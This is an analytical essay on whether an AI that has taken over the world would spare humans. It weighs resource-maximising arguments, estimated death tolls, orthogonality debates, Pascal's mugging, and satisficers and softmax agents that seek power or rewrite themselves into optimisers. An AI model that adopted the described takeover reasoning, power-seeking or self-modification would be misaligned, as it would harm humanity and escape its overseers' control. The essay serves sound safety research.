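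An optimiser whose utility function valued human survival would still choose the way of achieving it that used the fewest resources. Greenblatt estimates that preserving Earth would probably use less than a billionth of the available resources. Keeping people in shelters while the oceans boiled would use even less, and keeping them only as computer simulations of their brains might use about a trillionth. If the utility function valued all three equally, argmax would return the simulations, because they leave slightly more for everything else. People would keep the Earth only if the utility function also valued the Earth, or at least the wishes of those who want to live there.

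### Slight concern and slight spending

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes called it a fallacy to assume that a machine that cares about us slightly will devote a slight share of its resources to us. If he values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents, he will buy only peaches unless he wants variety, rather than spending one per cent of his fruit budget on apples. Similarly, if preserving Earth means losing one galaxy in a billion, the machine will preserve Earth only if it prefers Earth to a whole galaxy of a hundred billion stars.

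A reader commenting on Greenblatt's notes imagines a machine that loses one unit of utility for every human it kills and gains 1,000 units from every star it uses. It would lose eight billion units by killing eight billion people, as much as it gains from eight million stars. The machine would therefore give up the Sun to avoid killing us. The reader also expects it to slow its expansion for our sake. But if slowing down meant losing a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, the machine would lose 12,500 times as much by sparing us as by killing us, so it would kill us.

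A larger universe makes humans less safe from this machine, because the value it puts on our lives is fixed, while the number of galaxies it loses to a month's delay grows with the number it could reach. The opposite is true of a machine whose utility levels off as it gains resources. The more galaxies it has, the less utility it loses by giving one up, and the more easily a slight concern for humans can outweigh that loss. People who find it obvious that a machine with a whole universe could spare us one planet may be assuming, without noticing, that its utility levels off in this way.

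Greenblatt replied that he wasn't assuming diminishing returns. He defines slight concern as enough for the machine to give up between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, however many it has. He grants that a machine that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour humans just because they were using the matter first. But people also care about what they do to others, and he thinks even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

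He answers the charge of fallacy with this definition, but it makes slight concern a much stronger requirement than the name suggests. A machine could have thousands of human-like preferences and still not meet it. Another commenter doubted that an advanced mind would set aside a fixed share of its wealth in this way, because a general habit of doing so would make it less effective.

### Trade, knowledge and other powerful agents

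An indifferent machine could also have practical reasons to keep us alive. These count toward c in the inequality, because killing us would mean losing whatever we could provide. *Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to a future AI, appeals to one such reason, which is that a machine about to become far more knowledgeable doesn't yet know what it may want to learn from Earth's living things. It could try to recreate them later, but that would probably take a lot of resources, and the recreated humans would be less likely to trust it.

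The machine might be able to keep most of this information without keeping anybody alive, by scanning people and storing the results. The same problem arises if it plans to trade with aliens who care about us. Soares finds it plausible that a machine would save people's brain states and sell them, but most people would say those who were scanned had died before the sale. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* added that some buyers might pay for a free human civilisation with its own star, and others for perfectly preserved specimens.

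Greenblatt puts more weight on trade than on kindness. He thinks it likely that powerful beings somewhere would trade resources for our survival, and if sparing us takes a billionth of the optimiser's resources or less, only a few of them would have to be willing. The small amount supports his case, but it also makes it easier for others to trade for a different outcome. We can expect trade to save us only if we think the highest bidders would want people kept alive and their wishes respected.

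### Estimates of how many would survive

A forum question from September 2024, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?*, still described the exchange between Soares and Christiano as unresolved. Several people have since estimated how deadly a takeover would be. John Clark Levin published his figures in 2026 in response to Greenblatt, and he expects far more deaths than Greenblatt does. All the estimates in the table assume that AI systems acting against their developers' intentions have taken control of the world.

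| Source | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Billions of people die | About 50% |
| Greenblatt, replying to Soares | More than 99% of people die | 50%, later revised to 20% |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Everyone dies | 25% |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Expected share of people who die | 50% |
| Levin, 2026 | Expected share of people who die | 89% |

In his 2025 notes, Greenblatt agrees with Soares that if machines had all the power and no reason to keep humans alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. He puts the chance that the machines would have at least a small motivation to keep us alive at about 85 per cent, and the chance that this motivation wouldn't be enough at about 20 per cent. That leaves roughly a 70 per cent chance that small motivations save most people from dying this way. They might not be enough if the machines were impatient, were racing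 one another, or never got round to such a minor goal. After allowing for the possibility of stronger concern, he estimates a 15 per cent chance that industrial growth kills everyone. Most of the remaining extinction risk comes from machines that kill people to gain or keep power, or because they want to.

He later became less optimistic. In the comments on his notes, he gave a chance of about 35 per cent that machines would intrinsically care enough to use more than a ten-billionth of their resources on us. He gave a chance of about 75 per cent that trade would give them enough reason to do so, provided that they cared about such trade and nobody offered them more for something else. He raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth would kill more than half of humanity to 35 per cent, and put the chance of something like extinction at 25 per cent.

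The reader with the eight-billion-unit machine put the chance that machines would care about us even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. His main reason is that if developers had managed to instil real concern for humans, there probably wouldn't have been a takeover, so we should expect machines that take over to care less than machines in general. This is a good reason to lower Greenblatt's estimate of kindness, though it has less force against his estimate of trade, which relies on other beings caring about us.

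Levin thinks the middle outcomes, in which billions die and billions survive, are unlikely. He expects people to fight rather than wait passively while the oceans boiled, so either they would stop the machine or it would have a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, power grids and armies hold deaths down until they fail, and then deaths can rise very quickly. He compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. Of those that do, about half kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would kill half the passengers.

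Counting futures with and without a takeover, he estimates a 29 per cent chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves a tiny number of people in something like a zoo. He sees a 63 per cent chance that it kills less than one per cent of the population, and only an 8 per cent chance of anything in between. His argument is convincing if people can still threaten the machine, but weaker if the machine is so powerful that resistance would barely inconvenience it, because it could then move people into shelters whether they fought or not.

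Levin also doubts that a rogue machine would compare human lives with future galaxies at all. He says that when present-day AI systems defy people, they have usually lapsed into a confused or malicious persona. A machine like that might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed itself, and we could infer little about what it would do from a small g or a slight concern for humans.

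## Is it irrational to take so much for so little?

Many people who first hear this argument reply that no rational agent would darken a planet for half a billionth more sunlight, but they can mean different things by it. Some think the gain couldn't be worth the effort, and some think a sensible agent stops when it has enough. Others expect a truly intelligent machine to see that its goal isn't worth pursuing, and still others think it foolish to let such tiny numbers decide anything. These objections need separate answers, because a machine could be sensible about effort and still have an absurd goal.

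### The cost of working out what to do

An optimiser already counts the effort of carrying out a plan, and stops if that outweighs the gain. It is harder to say how it should treat the effort of finding the best plan, since it has to spend some of that effort before it has any scores to compare.

*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) begins with a remark Savage made about this problem in 1967. Someone betting on a remote digit of π already knows enough to work it out. Expected utility theory therefore requires him to bet as if he had done so, even if the calculation would cost more than the prize. Suppose he wins $1 for guessing correctly whether the digit is odd or even. A blind guess is worth 50 cents on average, and computing the digit would add only another 50 cents, so he would be foolish to pay $5 for the computation.

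The social scientist Herbert Simon had already proposed a less demanding kind of rationality in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He found no evidence that people carry out the calculations of the classical theory in any complex situation. He estimated that in the middle of a chess game, the next eight moves by each player can go in about 10²⁴ ways. By looking for a clearly good move instead of the best one, he could cut the variations he had to examine to fewer than 100.

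Simon's main example is a man selling his house, who regards any price above $15,000 as satisfactory. Simon gives two replies to the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000. The seller may never face that choice, because offers often arrive one at a time and he must accept or refuse each before he sees the next. Or extra money above a certain price may be worth so little to him that treating all satisfactory prices as equal is a good approximation. An exact optimiser, however, would still act on whatever difference remained.

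An optimiser can also accept an offer without waiting for a better one. Simon shows that the seller's best acceptance price on any day equals the average price he can expect if he doesn't sell that day. Suppose he gets one offer a day for three days, each equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and must take the last one. The last offer is worth $15,000 on average, so on the second day he should accept anything above that. On the first day, waiting is therefore worth

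½ × $17,500 + ½ × $15,000 = $16,250

and he should accept any offer above $16,250, although a higher one may come tomorrow. If he had a hundred days and didn't mind waiting, his first acceptance price would be about $19,800. An optimiser with plenty of time and cheap ways to search can therefore afford to be very hard to satisfy.

To calculate these prices, the seller needs almost complete information about the offers he can expect on every later day. Simon thinks real sellers do without it. They start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in, without calculating any probabilities. More generally, people raise their standards when they easily find good options and lower them when they don't. How well this works depends on the environment, which was the subject of a second paper by Simon in 1956. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, describes the structure of the agent's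 environment as one of the most important factors in Simon's account.

Defending the classical theory by treating "calculate first, then choose" as one more plan leads to a regress, because deciding whether calculating is worthwhile also takes thought. Thorstad's *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* gives the example of a person deciding how much to save for retirement. She could just pick an amount, or first choose a method for working it out. Before that, she could consider how to choose a method, and so on without end.

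Lipman offers a way out of this regress. He imagines an agent who can take $100 or a second prize. The second prize might be nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent can see the number but doesn't know whether it is prime. If someone picked it at random, the chance that it is prime is about one in 1,150, so the second prize is worth about $199.83 on average. Testing the number first would gain him $100 in one case out of 1,150, so the test is worth about nine cents. But he may not know how long the test takes or whether his computer can run it. He could buy a book of algorithms to find out, but then he might wonder whether the book was worth buying.

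Lipman starts with the set of actions and adds the ways of deciding among them, then the ways of deciding among those, and so on. He looks for a *fixed point*, a set of options O such that

O = 𝒟(O)

where 𝒟(O) is the set of options the agent has for resolving its uncertainty about the options in O. At a fixed point, another round adds nothing new. Carrying out one round for every whole number is not always enough to reach such a set. But mathematicians can define sequences that continue after all the whole numbers, and Lipman proves that a long enough sequence always reaches a fixed point. The agent doesn't have to think through this sequence. The theorist uses it to describe the agent's situation completely, and Lipman then assumes that the agent takes whichever option looks best to it.

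Thorstad doubts that such a description has much to do with the problems limited agents face. The effort needed to solve each higher problem grows quickly, while the benefit soon becomes negligible. He also discusses the economist Frank Knight, who wrote in 1921 that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when deliberation takes more effort than it is worth. Most philosophers would like to avoid that paradox, but they can agree with Knight that one should sometimes stop thinking.

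None of this gives an indifferent machine a reason to spare us. A machine that wanted energy and stopped thinking early would act on its best guess, and building more collectors would usually be a good guess. Leaving a gap that followed Earth around its orbit would take more planning. Limited thought could save Earth if the machine never noticed that it could use the light, but it could also doom Earth by causing the machine to miss a reason to spare it.

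### Turning down a free snack

Simon's seller refuses to wait for a better price because he can't be sure that one will come. In *Beyond Optimizing* (1989), the philosopher Michael Slote went further, arguing that it can be rational to turn down something better even when you know you can have it. Suppose you have had a good lunch and are working next to a fridge full of free snacks. You would enjoy one, and you aren't on a diet or too busy to eat, but you leave them alone because you are content as you are. Slote doesn't think this is irrational, and most people have probably done it.

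The philosopher Philip Pettit objected that you need a reason to decline a better option when taking it has no downside. If you judge that having the snack is better, you have a reason to take it. If declining it doesn't save you time or money or spare you regret, it is hard to see what reason you could have for going without.

If you decline the snack because you value moderation or dislike the feeling of always wanting more, you may prefer to go without. Going without would then have the higher utility, and an optimiser with your preferences would also decline the snack. Slote's example challenges argmax only if you decline an option that you rank higher overall.

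Slote's defender could reply that "I have enough" is a complete reason. Pettit assumes that a reason for choosing an option must show that it is at least as good as the alternatives, which Slote denies. Neither side can easily prove its case without assuming it. Slote's position is helped by the fact that a moderate person can be consistent. If she treats every outcome above a certain level as equally good, her preferences can satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and nobody can exploit those preferences to drain her money through a series of trades.

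One can also defend stopping at enough as a policy. Thorstad describes someone booking a hotel room for a conference who takes the first one that costs less than $150, has at least three stars, offers breakfast and is within five miles. This saves her a long search, but she may reject an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, then book a barely adequate one for nearly $150. If she saw the two side by side, she would probably change her mind. The policy makes sense because it saves effort, so this defence no longer applies once both rooms are in front of her. Nor does it apply to the machine, which has already compared the two shells and calculated that one yields slightly more.

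Even if Slote is right, he has shown only that an agent can rationally decline the extra light. To show that the machine is irrational to take it, one would have to show that rationality requires it to decline. A person who takes the free snack isn't irrational. And if the machine treated all outcomes above some level as equal, the two shells would only tie.

People also admire moderation because it leaves more for others, but an indifferent machine has no such reason for it.

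### Would an intelligent machine question its goal?

An AI that could rebuild the Solar System could surely also ask whether paperclips are worth making. Müller and Cannon (2021) make this objection precise in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They reconstruct the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

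They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. To escape human control, a machine needs *general intelligence*, which is like human intelligence but greater. The orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find good means to a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

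Müller and Cannon think that using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout doesn't help. A generally intelligent machine could reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do. A merely instrumental machine might be no danger, because a program that considers only a chessboard won't try to seize a power station. To become dangerous, it would have to consider the world outside the game, which Müller and Cannon call widening the frame. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who may realise that losing a battle will help to win the war. They see no reason why a machine that could widen the frame this far would not go on to question its own goal.

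Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with an imaginary, hugely improved version of DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo. According to the usual argument, the program can work out that it won't win if someone switches it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances, but it can't work out that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that one should keep promises. Müller and Cannon find where this argument draws the line arbitrary.

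In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replies that the machine can think about all these things but may conclude that some of them are false, just as a very intelligent machine would be less likely than we are to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, then killing everyone has zero utility when it doesn't change the number of wins. If it means breaking the Ten Commandments or reducing the world's happiness, the machine can agree that killing everyone would do that and carry on, because it cares only about Go.

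The machine can also reflect on its goal, but it would judge any replacement by the goal it already has, so a paperclip maximiser would usually refuse to change. Häggström gives an exception in which a stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser agrees. The maximiser would agree, because there would then be more paperclips than if it refused.

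Müller and Cannon rightly point out that people do change their goals on reflection. Häggström suggests that this is because we don't know clearly what our final goals are, if we have any, so we try different ones until something feels right. This explains how a human and a paperclip maximiser can differ in this way without one being less intelligent than the other. But it leaves open whether a real machine would be more like the maximiser or like us. If training produced conflicting aims, the machine might well revise them when it thought about them. It would then not be an optimiser with a fixed utility function, at least until it had finished revising them.

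The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Richard Loosemore have made related objections. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker argues that intelligence includes the ability to balance conflicting goals and understand what people mean, so a machine without that ability would be too stupid to threaten us. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), Loosemore considers a machine that is meant to make people happy and decides to do so by putting everyone on a drug. It knows its designers would consider this a mistake, but it trusts its own reading of the instruction completely. Loosemore thinks a machine that reasoned so badly would make too many other errors to become superintelligent.

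These are good objections to stories in which a brilliant machine misunderstands a simple request. They have less force if the machine understands the request but has a different goal. Balancing goals helps only if the machine has another goal to weigh against the first. A paperclip maximiser could know exactly what its designers intended without sharing their goal. Loosemore's machine is harder to dismiss if its goal is to do what its designers meant, because then its knowledge of their intentions is a reason not to use the drug.

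Several conditions must hold for reflection to save us from a machine whose only goal is paperclips. Häggström groups the first three in the table under the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" and discusses the last one separately.

| What has to be true | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants (moral realism) | The machine has no such truth to discover |
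| Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them (the kind of cognitivism he has in mind) | The machine never finds out |
| Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them acts on them (the kind of internalism he has in mind) | The machine knows but doesn't care |
| They forbid sacrificing humanity | The machine sacrifices us for moral reasons |

Philosophers dispute each of the first three conditions. Someone who thought each condition 70 per cent likely, given that the ones above it held, would put the chance of all four at about 24 per cent. Häggström is sceptical of the first three, but he accepts that they might hold and that, if they did, they would defeat most of his argument. He therefore treats them as lowering the risk without removing it.

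The last condition matters. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, though they don't endorse this view. Häggström recalls a passage in which Bostrom supposes that the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A machine that followed this morality would have reason to turn all matter, including us, into whatever arrangement produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom proposed keeping the Milky Way for humans and giving the other galaxies to this project. A machine that strictly maximised pleasure would use the Milky Way too, for the same reason that it would use Earth's sunlight.

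The resource argument is compatible with moral realism. One can believe that killing everyone for paperclips is objectively wrong and also that a machine could know this without being moved by it. The objection needs values that bind every rational agent if it is to rule out the paperclip maximiser altogether. A more modest objection would be that machines trained on human writing are likely to pick up our habit of questioning goals. This doesn't require binding values, but it is a claim about training and doesn't make the maximiser irrational.

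Müller and Cannon say their conclusion may be wrong, and they accept that instrumental AI could do very great damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Long shots and small gains

Philosophers call an agent *fanatical* if it would give up any certain benefit for a chance, however tiny, of a large enough one. The best-known case is Bostrom's story "Pascal's mugging", which *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues. A stranger offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal thinks there is one chance in ten quadrillion that the man can deliver. If each happy day is worth one unit of utility to him, the offer has an expected utility of 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100. The wallet is worth only 1, so he hands it over.

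*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) shows how hard it is to find a theory that tells an agent to ignore long shots like this without having some other odd consequence. In its example, you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 0.999, then one that gives you 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks like a good deal, because it multiplies the prize by ten and lowers your chance of getting it by only a tenth of a per cent. But after 50,000 swaps, your ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working, and you die shortly afterwards.

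A theory can treat cases like this in three ways. Beckstead and Thomas call it *reckless* if it recommends every swap and ranks the last ticket above the first. Such a theory implies that for any certain prize and any probability above zero, some finite prize would be worth more at that probability. They call a theory *timid* if it recommends refusing a swap at some point, however much larger the next prize is and however small the extra risk. The third kind of theory recommends every swap but still ranks the first ticket above the last, which violates transitivity.

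If one maximises expected utility, the choice between recklessness and timidity depends on whether utility has a ceiling. Let u(x) be the utility of a prize x, with zero for getting nothing. If utility has no ceiling, then for any certain prize x and any probability p we can find a prize y with u(y) greater than u(x)/p, and so

p × u(y) > u(x)

This makes the agent reckless. Now suppose that utility never exceeds a ceiling M. If a prize x is worth 99.9 per cent of M, then no other prize can justify lowering the chance of winning by more than a tenth of a per cent. The closer x is to M, the smaller the reduction the agent will accept, so the agent is timid.

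Reckless and timid theories both have uncomfortable consequences. According to Beckstead and Thomas, a reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite prize, however small, above every finite prize. A timid theory can make today's best choice depend on events in remote parts of space and time that we can't affect. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour giving up transitivity either.

Some long shots are also more reasonable than they look. The essay *On expected utility, part 2* compares saving one life for certain with a one per cent chance of saving 1,000. Suppose you would always give up saving some number of people for a 50 per cent chance of saving twice as many. Seven such trades turn one certain life into a 0.8 per cent chance of saving 128 people, which is clearly worse than a one per cent chance of saving 1,000. If the certain option would save one of the 1,000 at random, the long shot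 also gives each of them ten times the chance of surviving. The essay concedes that the same reasoning leads to fanaticism if utility has no ceiling.

If Pascal allows for how bad people are at estimating tiny probabilities, he will turn down some long shots, but he will still hand over his wallet for a large enough promise. Russell's example has two equally common kinds of mugger, whose chances of being honest are 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻²⁰. Pascal can't tell them apart, so whichever kind he guesses, the average chance that the mugger is honest is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Suppose each mugger offers what seems to Pascal a 50 per cent profit on his wallet. If Pascal takes the mugger for the more honest kind, the offer is really worth about 0.75 times the value of the wallet, and he should refuse. If he takes him for the less honest kind, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as many days, so the offer is really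 worth more than 7,500 times the value of the wallet, and he should accept.

The machine that closes the last gap around the Sun isn't betting on an unlikely outcome. The table compares its choice with Pascal's wager and with that of a machine that has to make sure at least one car is pink and has already painted two. The units of utility differ from row to row, so only the pattern matters.

| Choice | Chance that it makes the difference | Gain if it does | Expected gain |
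|---|---|---|---|
| Give the mugger the wallet | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10¹⁸ | 100, less 1 for the wallet |
| Close the gap in the shell | Nearly 1 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | About 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Paint a third car | Just under 10⁻⁶ | 1 | Just under 10⁻⁶ |

For open-ended goals, the resource argument relies on a small but almost certain gain. Anyone who buys the cheaper of two identical tins of soup acts for the same kind of gain. The charge of fanaticism therefore doesn't apply to this version of the argument. A paperclip maximiser with unbounded utility would recklessly gamble on a tiny chance of a huge payoff, but it doesn't need to be reckless to seek the sunlight that reaches Earth.

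For satiable goals, the argument does depend on tiny probabilities. The machine with the cars keeps working to reduce an already very small chance of failure. But its utility can't exceed 1, so it is timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense. It would refuse a million extra pink cars if accepting them made it even slightly less likely to end up with at least one. People who find it absurd to use up a star to keep a button pressed slightly more reliably are objecting to this extreme caution.

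They could argue, as Smith and Monton have, that a sensible agent ignores very small probabilities. If the machine ignored any chance below one in a million, it would stop after two cars. But a machine that ignored 10,000 separate risks of just under one in a million would have nearly a one per cent chance of disaster. The rule also wouldn't stop the machine with the shell, because its gain is nearly certain.

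Ignoring small chances could even make things worse for us. The optimiser left the gap open when closing it carried a one-in-a-billion risk of losing everything, but a machine that ignored such risks would close it. Christiano suggests that a machine might spare us in case it is living in a simulation. That reason also relies on a small chance of a large reward, so a machine that ignored small chances would not act on it.

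### Irrational is not the same as unlikely

Even if one of these charges succeeded, and taking a planet's light for a trivial gain were irrational, a machine might still do it. Thorstad discusses a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many highly intelligent people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. If intelligent people can get a simple sum wrong, an intelligent machine might also act irrationally, and losing their sunlight would harm people just as much if it did.

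To turn the charge of irrationality into a prediction, one has to explain why irrational machines wouldn't be built or wouldn't get far. Loosemore argues that the same bad reasoning would keep the machine from becoming powerful. This explanation works best for mistakes that affect everything an agent does, such as misreading plain evidence, and badly for a strange goal, because a machine could reason well about metals, markets and people with paperclips as its only goal.

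If the paperclip maximiser breaks no rule of rationality, that shows only that such a machine is possible in principle, not that one is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* separates two claims that people easily confuse: that very few combinations of high intelligence and motivation are impossible, and that high intelligence is about equally likely to come with any motivation. Häggström's reply to Müller and Cannon supports only the first. A developer who trains a machine to be helpful may be much more likely to get a flawed helper than a paperclip maximiser, even if both would be perfectly rational by their own standards.

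## Would a rule that weighs the size of a gain behave differently?

An argmax optimiser closes the last gap in its shell because it picks the highest-scoring option, however small the margin. We could prevent this by changing its utility function, or by keeping that function and changing the rule it uses to choose. Several rules take account of the size of the margin, and we can try each of them on the choice between a full shell around the Sun and a shell with a gap for Earth, which scores 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ less.

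### Ignoring small gains

The simplest rule ignores any gain below a fixed threshold. Suppose the machine keeps to a default plan unless another plan beats it by at least 10⁻⁶. We also have to fix the scale, because multiplying all the utilities by a million would otherwise change the choice, so we give the full shell a score of 1 and no shell a score of 0. If the default is the shell with a gap, the full shell's lead is about 2,200 times smaller than the threshold, so the machine leaves the gap and Earth still gets sunlight.

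The result depends largely on the default. If the default were the full shell, the machine would have no reason to open a gap, since it would gain nothing. If the default were to build nothing, both shells would be much better than the default, and the rule wouldn't determine which one to build.

The result also depends on how the machine groups its options. The full shell can be divided into 2.2 billion equal panels, each of which collects as much light as Earth receives. If the machine starts with nothing and considers the panels one at a time, each gain is below the threshold, so it never builds a shell. About 2,200 panels together are enough to pass the threshold. If the machine considers batches of 2,500, each batch adds about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, so it builds them all, including the one that leaves Earth in the dark. Earth is safe only if the machine considers Earth's panel separately.

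People have thresholds too, because they can't perceive very small differences. In 1956 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce imagined 401 cups of coffee. The first contains one cube of sugar, the last contains five, and each cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. A drinker who prefers one cube to five is still indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, because he can't taste the difference.

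Luce called this pattern of preferences a *semiorder*. In its simplest form there is a utility function u and a threshold δ, and the agent prefers A to B exactly when

u(A) − u(B) > δ

Otherwise it is indifferent or prefers B. Preference is still transitive, because if A beats B by more than δ and B beats C by more than δ, then A beats C by more than 2δ. Indifference isn't transitive, as the coffee example shows, so the agent violates one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

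Losses too small to notice can therefore add up. If someone swaps the drinker's cup for the next sweeter one 400 times, he never objects, and he ends up with coffee he dislikes. Similarly, if a machine with a finished shell agreed to every request that lowered its utility by less than 10⁻⁶, it would have no shell left after 2.2 billion requests for a gap. It could avoid this by measuring the loss from the full shell instead of from whatever remained. But then it would refuse after about 2,200 gaps, so Earth would keep its light only if somebody had requested its gap before then.

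### A weighted lottery

Softmax has no threshold, and it gives every plan some chance:

P(plan) = e^(E[U | plan] / T) / (sum of e^(E[U | plan′] / T) over all plans′)

T is the *temperature*. At a high temperature the rule chooses almost at random, and as T approaches zero it behaves more like argmax. If one plan's expected utility is higher than another's by d, the rule is e^(d/T) times as likely to choose it.

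At a temperature of 0.001, the machine is only 1.00000045 times as likely to choose the full shell as the shell with a gap. This near-indifference doesn't make it leave Earth alone, because it still chooses the full shell about half the time.

| Temperature | Chance that the machine chooses the full shell over the gap |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 50.00001% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 61% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 99% |
| 10⁻¹¹ | Almost 100% |

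Raising the temperature never pushes the chance of choosing the better of two options below a half. At a temperature of 1, a machine choosing among the two shells and no shell would build nothing about 15 per cent of the time, which would make it a poor tool for collecting sunlight, and it would still build the full shell about 42 per cent of the time.

If the machine chooses again every year, with an even chance of keeping the gap each time, and can't reopen a gap once it has closed it, the gap has less than one chance in a thousand of lasting ten years. If the machine has 99 slightly different designs for a full shell and one design with a gap, and all 100 score almost the same, the gap has about a 1 per cent chance of being chosen. Listing the same kind of plan many times therefore greatly changes the odds under softmax, though it would make no difference under argmax.

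### Good enough

A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set level. If the level is 0.99, both shells pass, and the definition doesn't determine which one the machine builds. It may take the first acceptable plan it finds or pick one at random. Arbital makes the same point about the machine that has to paint a car pink. If any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95 is acceptable, so is one that uses vast resources to reach 0.99999999.

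The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong raises a further problem in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. He imagines a satisficer that gets one unit of utility per paperclip and has a target expected utility of 9. Once it assigns a 90 per cent probability to having made ten paperclips, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9. This meets the target, so it does not need to make more paperclips or keep counting the ones it has.

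But suppose it can rewrite its own program. An optimiser with the same utility function would do at least as well in expectation, unless other agents punished it for being an optimiser. If making ten paperclips requires a complicated plan and the rewrite is simple, the easiest acceptable plan may be to become an optimiser, which would then work out how to make them.

Some commenters correctly objected that a satisficer that has already reached its target has no reason to change, but it has no reason to stay as it is either, since both plans meet the target. Arbital describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because a satisficer accepts its own way of choosing but accepts others too. Instead of rewriting itself, it could build a separate optimiser, which might keep optimising after the satisficer's target was met. The satisficer might also take the highest-scoring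 option in many smaller steps of its reasoning, because that is as easy as taking any other good one.

Armstrong later endorsed a commenter's example in which a satisficer has to become an optimiser to meet its target. Sally has a target of 9 paperclips and appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she declines, she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, so her expected utility before the toss is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. As an optimiser she would decline the 9 and get 10, which would raise her expected utility to 9 and meet her target, so she turns herself into an optimiser.

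This example assumes that Sally chooses one step at a time. If she could choose a complete plan before the toss and stick to it, "decline the 9 and take the 10" would reach her target without any rewriting. She would still behave like an optimiser in this game, but when several plans reached the target, she could choose any of them.

It also matters whether the target applies to the average or to each outcome. A one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected utility of 10, so Armstrong's satisficer would accept the gamble, although it would almost certainly end up with nothing. A machine that counted only the first nine paperclips in any outcome would reject it. But that machine could be an ordinary optimiser with a bounded utility function, and it might keep checking its nine paperclips for ever.

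In 2017 Armstrong described agents that generally don't want to become optimisers. They maximise a function of expected utility that rises in some places and falls in others. For example, a machine could score each plan by

−(E[U | plan] − 9)²

which is highest when the expected number of paperclips is exactly nine. Turning into an optimiser that expected to make a million paperclips would be a terrible plan by this measure. The machine also has less reason for endless checking than one that wants exactly nine paperclips to exist, because its target concerns its own expectation, which can be exactly nine even if the number of paperclips is uncertain. Unfortunately, it is equally happy with a one in a billion chance of nine billion paperclips.

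### Keeping options open

A softmax agent or a satisficer aims less strictly for the best result than an optimiser does, but that does not necessarily make it less likely to gather power. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extend the earlier theorems about optimal policies to show that many such rules share the optimiser's tendency to keep options open. They illustrate this with a simplified *Pac-Man* that has three possible endings. A ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, but he can end up with a cherry or an apple if he goes right.

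The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three endings in six ways, and death has each value in two of them. The table gives the chance that Pac-Man survives under each of three rules. The satisficer here picks at random among the endings worth at least 3.

| Utility of death | Optimiser | Softmax with temperature 1 | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
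| 0 | 1 | Nearly 1 | 1 |

The optimiser and the softmax agent favour survival in four of the six orders. The satisficer favours survival in two and is evenly split in the other four. Even an agent that always picked the ending with the lowest utility would survive in four of the six, because the agent survives in two of the three possible endings.

The general condition is that the rule is *retargetable*, which roughly means that whenever it favours a smaller set of outcomes, we can rearrange its settings so that it favours a larger set. If n different rearrangements do this for every such setting, and they never produce the same settings twice, then the rule favours the larger set under at least n times as many settings as the smaller one. Any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes has this property if the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one.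 A rule that always sends Pac-Man to the ghost doesn't have it, because changing the utilities doesn't affect what the rule does.

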